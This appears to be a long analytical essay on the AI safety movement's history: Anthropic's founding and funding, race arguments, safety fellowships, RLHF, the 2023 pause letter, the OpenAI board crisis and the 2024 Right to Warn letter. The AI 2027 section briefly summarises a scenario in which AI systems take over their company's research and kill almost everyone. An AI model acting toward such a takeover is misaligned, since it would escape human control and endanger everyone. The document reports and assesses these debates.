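Dario Amodei became OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy. After a dispute with the company's leaders, they left and founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). All four people in Open Philanthropy's disclosure eventually took roles at Anthropic: Dario as chief executive, Daniela as president, Christiano for a time as a trustee, and Karnofsky as an employee.

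Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million. The investor James McClave, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. Bankman-Fried, the donor behind the FTX Future Fund, led the second round in 2022. Anthropic also named two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors in that round. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again.

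This is the best evidence that a safety network can supply a new developer with capital. Both rounds were led by people who were known for their concern about AI and knew the founders' circles well. The founders could probably have raised money elsewhere, since their team's earlier work included GPT-3, then the best-known language model (Anthropic, 2021). But ordinary investors might have offered less or wanted a product sooner. Tallinn and the others therefore probably helped Anthropic start larger and with more freedom, even if it could have existed without them.

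### The case for getting there first

Altman's reasoning in May 2015 is an example of how worry about AI can become a reason to build it. The argument is that someone will develop the technology, so a careful developer should do it before a careless one does. Anyone who accepts this has to move fast, because a careful developer gains little by coming second.

Amodei applied similar reasoning inside OpenAI, as the journalist Karen Hao recounts in *Empire of AI* (2025). After GPT-2, the company's second large language model, he argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make the model safe. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually, but Altman and other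 leaders backed him.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. After OpenAI offered access to it in June 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed for larger models of their own. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had already brought DeepMind a memo on the benefits of scaling language models when he moved there in 2019.

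Hao thinks others would not have done the same without OpenAI, at least for years. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal.

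Defenders can use the same history to argue that executives at several companies might soon have agreed to scale anyway, because their researchers already wanted to. And if rivals held back until ChatGPT, publishing GPT-3 did less to start the race than critics claim. Hao's evidence best supports the claim that OpenAI brought large investment forward, though nobody can measure by how many years.

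The same argument can also justify founding one company after another, because a new founder may see even a careful developer as careless. Musk distrusted DeepMind and helped to found OpenAI, and Amodei's group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023. Four developers that each hope to lead may leave one another less time than a single developer would have had.

### Where trainees go

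A young company also needs staff, and safety training programmes produce people who understand large models. Most of their graduates seem to stay in safety work. MATS says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. The 80% presumably includes alumni on frontier labs' alignment teams, so it does not show how many work for labs.

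A minority of MATS graduates work on capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. In a 2024 survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, only three alumni described their work that way. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve safety. In more recent MATS data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by about eight to one.

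A separate count of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, found that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Its author sorted the jobs using AI tools and quick personal judgement, and offers the results only as a rough guide. None of these figures shows whether someone who trains models at Anthropic would have done so without a fellowship. Many applicants are strong programmers whom the labs might have hired anyway.

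Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that a new safety researcher adds more than a new capabilities researcher because far fewer people do safety work. Other defenders illustrate this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sent 500 people to each side, safety staff would grow by 50% and capabilities staff by 5%. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

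That calculation works if danger depends on the ratio. If danger depends instead on how soon very powerful systems arrive, adding 500 capabilities researchers does harm however many safety researchers there are. Some critics also object that the two kinds of work overlap, since an alignment method that works only on current models may help a company build more advanced ones sooner.

Kidd has resisted a randomised trial, arguing that time is short and that admitting weaker fellows would waste the time of MATS's scarce mentors. Comparing past applicants who just got in with those who just missed out would avoid this problem, because it would not change whom MATS admits.

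### Safety research that improves products

The best-known method that serves both purposes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others published an influential version in 2017. They hoped to teach systems goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, and in one test they trained a simulated figure to do a backflip.

People watch two short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score the clips to predict these choices. If two clips score A and B, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. The system then trains to earn high scores. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of its interactions with its surroundings.

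With a language model, people compare pairs of answers instead of clips. They can then train the model to be polite and refuse some dangerous requests, but also to do what a customer asks, which is much of what made ChatGPT useful. According to Hao, Amodei's safety researchers joined the work on GPT-2 partly because they wanted to try human feedback on a model that could hold a real conversation. The research programme thus encouraged OpenAI to build larger models and made them easier to sell.

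Critics who doubt RLHF's safety benefits say that any company selling a chatbot would have tuned it to avoid offending customers and regulators. If they are right, companies would have needed something like RLHF anyway, and its inventors deserve less credit for safety and less blame for speeding up the industry. The timing is still uncertain, however, and if RLHF appeared two years earlier than it otherwise would have, it could have brought investment forward by two years.

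The same team's work on scaling laws has a weaker claim to be safety research. These laws describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. They help safety researchers anticipate progress, but they also help companies estimate what a larger model will be worth before paying for it. Amodei and several future colleagues at Anthropic published their results in January 2020, making them available to competitors. People who train safety researchers still discuss whether safety research can be separated from work that makes models more capable, and Kidd discussed the question in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

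### The dispute over joining a lab

People who join or found labs usually give three reasons. They can influence how a leading developer behaves, as Karnofsky hoped to do from OpenAI's board. They can study the most capable models. And they would rather the leading company be one that takes the risks seriously, because its rivals may copy its precautions, which Anthropic's supporters call a "race to the top". One defender accepts that GPT-3 shortened the time available but thinks it was better that both GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out sooner. 80,000 Hours was still recommending jobs at Anthropic in 2025.

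Critics inside the community judge founders by what they built, and say Amodei's group acted as "moderate accelerationists" by scaling GPT and then setting up a competitor. They think no later safety work could make up for the lost time. They also note that Anthropic began with internal research and cautious demonstrations and now sells its models to large companies and the military. Some argue that nobody should hasten AI, even if it would arrive anyway. They point to Timnit Gebru, who questioned the size of language models at Google while safety researchers at OpenAI were enlarging them.

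Much of the disagreement is about how likely a careful developer is to take the lead. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 15% if a careful one does, and that founding the careful company adds three percentage points either way by leaving everyone less time to prepare. Founding it then reduces the total risk only if it has more than a 60% chance of taking the lead from a careless company. A critic would add that commercial pressure may reduce the careful company's five-point advantage before it takes the lead.

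By September 2026, people on both sides of this dispute agreed that the danger was grave. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives", as Newport recounts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic as head of alignment science, responded by agreeing that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

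## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of hype

Until 2023 this dispute mostly stayed within the field. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity behind the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training larger models for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No leading lab agreed, and critics accused FLI of spreading hype about the technology it wanted to slow down.

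### Drafting, circulation and checks

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It did not call for a halt to AI research in general. FLI wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and binding on all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance. FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, labels for AI-generated media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

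According to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signers learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) recount in *Why They're Worried* that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication.

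The organisers collected signatures privately before publishing the letter, so it already had over 1,100 when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. In Granovetter's model, people join a crowd only once enough others have, and the crowd stops growing if nobody is willing to join at its current size. Collecting names in private is one way around this, because a professor who would never have signed first could open the page and find a thousand colleagues already listed.

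Somebody shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was ready, and pranksters added false names, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI tightened its checks and said on 31 March that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. FLI says it checks signatures on its open letters through email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the signer directly or found a public declaration online.

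The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months of publication, perhaps because they counted names that FLI had not yet checked. On 31 March, FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. Few of them had a boss likely to punish them for signing, so the letter is a poor test of whether networks make risky action safer.

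### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers what they had meant by signing. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred with a public email address and nearly all the early signers from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and about three quarters of the people they contacted did not take part.

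Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most did not share FLI's fear of an apocalypse. They were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. All the participants agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

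Three people signed the pause letter because they wanted to get others' attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures alone would change nothing. Joe Kwon said he would be happy even if the pause failed, as long as the public learned about the risks.

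Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The published list of signatories came close to creating common knowledge, in Chwe's sense, among researchers who had worried privately.

The interviews suggest the signatures are good evidence that many people wanted AI development to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they feared for human survival. FLI collected many signatures partly because people could sign without agreeing on the reasons for a pause.

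### After the letter

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that its letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It cited a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. The letter had a more direct effect at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which used it to press governments to adopt the agency's principles on AI ethics.

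In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Neither Altman nor Hassabis had signed the pause letter. A pause would have delayed their companies' next models, but the new statement did not commit them to any action.

FLI has organised more appeals since then, including a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration. The 2025 call has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

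Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signer, was already preparing to compete in AI. He was a director of X.AI Corp., which was formed on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, according to Nevada's business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). He had also bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter, according to a press report cited in Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*.

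When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed his AI company when he signed the pause letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" (Lopatto and Robertson, *OpenAI*, 2026). Savitt implied that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described (AP, *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial*, 2026).

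A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have done Musk little harm, because his new company had no model that good, and it might even have helped him. Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would hold OpenAI in place while other companies, many of which employed signers, caught up. FLI answered a similar objection about foreign rivals by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

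Musk may still have meant what he signed. Someone who wants everyone to stop but expects that no one will can support a pause and start a company in the same month. Altman had reasoned the same way in 2015. But in that case, Musk's signature is not evidence that he himself would hold back.

### The charge of hype

FLI had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, to support its statement that AI could pose profound risks. Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March through Gebru's DAIR Institute (2023). They supported some of FLI's proposals, such as labelling AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

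They objected most to FLI's description of AI systems as powerful digital minds. People who believe this may trust a chatbot too readily, and may blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. In their view, FLI had also ignored harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, and fake media was spreading. The four wanted laws forcing developers to document their training data and answer for what their products do. Mitchell added in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, with a gift of about €3.5 million.

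FLI's footnotes strengthen the charge of hype against it, because people alarmed by GPT-4 had relied on its maker and its maker's backer for evidence of how capable it was. To support the claim that AI was becoming as good as people at general tasks, FLI cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

Other critics say that such warnings are a form of advertising. If a company says its model might endanger the world, customers may conclude that the model is easily capable of office work. The warning is also more believable than a boast because it sounds like an admission. Critics often cite GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full version in 2019 for fear that people would use it to spread fake news, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay could have been publicity, or OpenAI could have been cautious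 and changed its mind when it had more evidence.

A later version of the charge is about regulation. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, accused some large companies of stirring up fear of extinction so that governments would burden their open-source competitors. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear for regulatory capture, or getting rules written in its own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich lab can pay for lawyers and audits that a start-up cannot afford. Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most powerful models.

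Sacks, however, wants to keep the government from restraining AI companies, while the DAIR authors want it to restrain them more. The charge of capture also fits FLI's letter badly, since a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have restricted a few of the largest developers.

### Sincerity, sacrifice and forecasts

Altman and Musk were already worried about AI in 2015, when they had no AI product to sell, so they probably did not invent the fear for marketing. But Altman also wanted to delay a call for regulation until OpenAI was under way, so he may have been both afraid and aware that fear could be useful.

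The advertising charge is weakest against people who have no product to promote. Many of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees were academics, some of them retired. Some lab staff have also denied any marketing motive, as several at Anthropic did in September 2026.

Some people have also left or lost jobs over their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. A company trying to impress customers would not normally plan to lose its best-known scientist. But Gebru also lost her job after criticising large language models on quite different grounds. These departures make it likely that both were sincere, but they don't show which of them was right.

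Correct forecasts are better evidence against the charge of hype, since hype means exaggeration. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He correctly predicted the spread of chatbots, limits on the export of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He deserves credit, though people are more likely to remember a successful forecast than the many that failed.

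The pause letter contains almost no testable predictions. FLI said it assumed that AI could match people at almost any task, and would do so sooner than many expected. It gave no date and admitted it might be wrong.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, who had by then left OpenAI, was more exact in *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* describes an imaginary company whose AI systems take over more and more of its own research. In the story, the systems program better than any person by March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. It has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone, and another in which they slow down in time.

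Critics thought the month-by-month detail made guesswork look like knowledge. The title also misled some readers. When the five published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought a later date was more likely than not.

*AI 2027* was detailed enough for people to check. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On the measures they could quantify, they found that AI had advanced at very roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. They judged most of their descriptions of events to be on schedule.

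At a constant 65% of the predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive about 49 months after publication instead of 32, in May 2029 rather than December 2027. The calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up once AI does most of the research. Progress so far has been slower than forecast, as critics of hype would expect, but the error is much smaller than the difference between the forecasters' views and those of people who think superintelligence is fantasy.

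The five forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution, though they did report an unflattering number. Their predictions for 2025 were also easier than the rest, and the results provide little evidence about whether AI can take over its own development, or whether it would turn against people if it did.

### Counting opinions that are not independent

*AI 2027* drew on comments from more than 100 people. Many of them had probably read the same books and forum posts, so their comments are not a hundred independent checks.

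Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose n people each estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Let σ² be the variance of their errors, a measure of how far off they tend to be. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of all n estimates then has an error variance of

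σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m independent people, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 people and a correlation r of 0.5, m is 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Adding more people barely raises m, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The table compares a group of 100 with one as large as the pause letter's list of signatories.

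| Correlation between errors | 100 opinions are worth | 31,810 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 31,810 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody has measured r for people who work on AI safety, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring it would be hard because r is about errors, and nobody can identify the errors without knowing the right answer, which is not yet known. If two doctors agree on a diagnosis, their agreement alone doesn't show whether they copied the same textbook or both examined the patient carefully.

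A low value of m doesn't make an opinion wrong. If 100 people learned a sound argument from one book, all 100 are right, but an outsider has less reason to be impressed by their number. She should assess the argument instead of counting its supporters. The same discount applies to critics of AI safety, who have their own friends, conferences and favourite papers.

In interviews, signers gave different reasons for concern. Winfield thought companies were doing bad engineering, Vardi was worried about political division, and James Koppel feared extinction. People who reach the same conclusion for different reasons are less likely to share one mistake. The letter may therefore deserve more weight as a call to slow down than as a warning of extinction, because the supporters of that warning had more of their reasoning in common.

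Another weakness of a signature list is that it includes only people who agreed, which the formula doesn't account for. Even if all 31,810 signers decided independently, the list would not show how many others saw the letter and chose not to sign.

### What warnings do to the public and to investors

The DAIR authors feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines. Some presented AI as a threat to humanity, some described present harms such as bias, and some described benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

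Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, so worry about one danger apparently does not reduce worry about another. Participants were much more concerned about immediate dangers than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It does not settle the version about institutions, because Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions right after they read headlines. Newspapers and legislators can only deal with a limited number of issues. If an editor drops a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction, readers never get the chance to worry about the software. Researchers would have to study what editors, officials and funders leave out to detect this effect.

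There is even less evidence that warnings attract customers or investors, as critics imply when they call them advertising. There seems to be no study showing that they do. Investment in AI rose enormously after 2023, but so did the models' abilities. The race between the largest companies had also begun before the letter. When Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", and Google's managers had already declared a "Code Red".

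A researcher could test whether fear attracts money by showing investors the same business plan with and without a warning about catastrophe and asking how much they would invest. Share prices in the days after the letter would be a poorer guide, because the release of GPT-4 only two weeks earlier could also have affected them. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence that fear can attract money is still the founding of OpenAI, when fear of AI helped persuade Musk, who already shared that fear.

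## Two letters by OpenAI staff: November 2023 and June 2024

Most people who signed the pause letter did not work for the companies they hoped to restrain, but OpenAI staff took part in two open letters over the following fifteen months. In November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about the risks of AI.

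### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 16 November 2023 four of them signed a document dismissing Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

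At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India (Business Insider, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, 2026). The directors were therefore partly worried about safety, but they presented the decision as a matter of trust, not as a way to slow AI development.

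Sutskever had set out the case in a 52-page memo to the other three. In sworn pretrial testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had believed what she told him and had not checked it with the other colleagues involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Much of the memo depended on one person's account, but its length made the evidence seem to come from more independent sources than it did.

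The directors kept their plan secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them. The secrecy also kept the directors from finding out how employees would react. Sutskever did not expect staff to "feel strongly either way".

He also recalled that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If his account is right, the directors could discuss a merger with a rival within two days but had no comparable support among their own staff.

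### From Friday to Monday

After the announcement, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to her testimony as reported by Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. In an online campaign, hundreds of employees posted hearts to show they wanted Altman back. Posting a heart took almost no effort, but it let colleagues see how many others were on Altman's side, so his support was close to common knowledge before anyone had to put their name to a threat.

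On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Murati began an exchange of 78 text messages that lasted into the next morning. He asked her whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati, the letter's most senior supporter, replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". A journalist at Fortune (2023) understood that a venture capital firm, which she didn't name, had helped to draft the letter. The employees had more help than staff who petition against their management usually get, though this doesn't show that they were insincere.

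That evening OpenAI told employees that the board had hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead an AI lab, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and it now offered OpenAI's employees a place to work together if they left.

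Murati signed the letter first. Sutskever also signed, three days after announcing Altman's dismissal, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. Early on Monday 20 November, Murati texted a Microsoft executive that the board seemed close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

McKay updated the signature count throughout Monday in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, from more than 650 at 11:45 am to more than 700 at 2:11 pm and about 737 at 6:58 pm. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

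In a threshold model, the first signers matter most, and here they were among the most powerful people in the company. Toner told the court that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". A hesitant engineer could see the names of her own managers and of a director who had voted for the dismissal.

### The price of signing and the price of refusing

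The signers demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They also wanted two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, according to Mobile World Live. They complained that the directors had not given evidence for their allegations. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes them as writing that they "may choose to" resign and join Microsoft, so signing did not commit anyone to leaving.

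The signers said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Salesforce offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, including employees on US visas, according to Fortune (2023). Wccftech, drawing on interviews by Business Insider, reports that Microsoft's offer was only verbal and that one employee doubted the company would replace the value of their OpenAI shares. Another said that nobody had wanted to work there. The threat to leave could still work if the directors believed it, even if the signers would have hated to carry it out.

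Employees also had a direct financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had offered to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Employees could expect the sale to fail if the company collapsed.

Suppose an engineer hoped to sell shares worth $1 million and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 20% to 90%. His return was then worth $700,000 to her. If her signature made his return a tenth of a percentage point more likely, signing gained her an expected $700. That small sum outweighed the risk of signing, because the directors could hardly punish 700 people they needed to keep the company running.

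Refusing to sign could be riskier than signing. Some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressured to sign. In a hypothetical case, Altman returns and holds a grudge against three people who refused. With 500 signatures, 270 employees have yet to sign, and each has a 1.1% risk of being one of the three. With 747 signatures, only 23 have not signed, and the risk for each is 13%. In reality too, each new name made the letter safer to sign and refusal more conspicuous.

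### What the November letter changed

The directors did not meet the staff's demands on Monday. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, investors were still pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose it. Negotiations resumed on Tuesday, and later that week the board agreed to reinstate him. Toner and McCauley left the board. Taylor, one of the two directors the staff had asked for, joined the new board and a committee that examined the dismissal.

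The letter probably contributed a lot to the outcome, since a board cannot run a company that has lost 97% of its staff. But the threat to leave was believable partly because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, and investors could also put pressure on the board. Nobody can say how the directors would have responded to the signatures alone.

The letter's effect on safety is harder to judge. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for very capable AI, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI closed her team and Superalignment, which worked on keeping superintelligence under human control. Altman's return may have made these closures easier, but OpenAI was under commercial pressure long before the letter. In September 2022 Murati complained to Altman that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue.

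### OpenAI's exit agreements

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, left OpenAI in May 2024. Days later the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would bar them from criticising the company for life. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

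That last condition made the agreement more effective. When a former employee stayed silent, her former colleagues could not tell whether she had no complaints or was afraid of losing a lot of money. People who would have spoken out together had no safe way to find one another.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had worked on governance at OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, that the law gave him little protection, and that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, called the clause that allowed it to do so an embarrassment, and promised to remove it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the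 non-disparagement terms.

Kokotajlo acted without knowing that anyone would join him, so his threshold for acting was close to zero. His refusal let journalists report on a named person with a large sum at stake, and OpenAI's retreat removed a penalty that other former employees faced for criticizing the company. That may have helped them more than a few hundred extra signatures, which would have spread the risk of a penalty across more people without removing it.

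### Thirteen signers and four principles

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking, they wrote, and ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

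- A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other financial benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff raise such concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

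The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

Their list of names shows where they thought the danger lay.

| Employer and status | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
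| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer still working at a frontier lab who gave his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which showed readers that eminent scientists took the anonymous signers seriously. They risked little by doing so, because none of them worked for the labs. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group for free, which reduced the signers' legal bills and gave them expert advice on what they could say, but could not make up for a lost salary.

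The signers made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the press report that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements with their employers might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but without more specifics outsiders could not check whether the danger inside the labs was as great as the signers feared. The case for the four principles was stronger, because readers could see without inside information that people who fear losing their shares will be reluctant to speak.

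### How the companies replied

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. According to The Decoder, the company pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. A hotline run by the company does not meet the second principle, because employees have to trust the company not to identify them and no independent organisation receives their reports. Google declined to comment.

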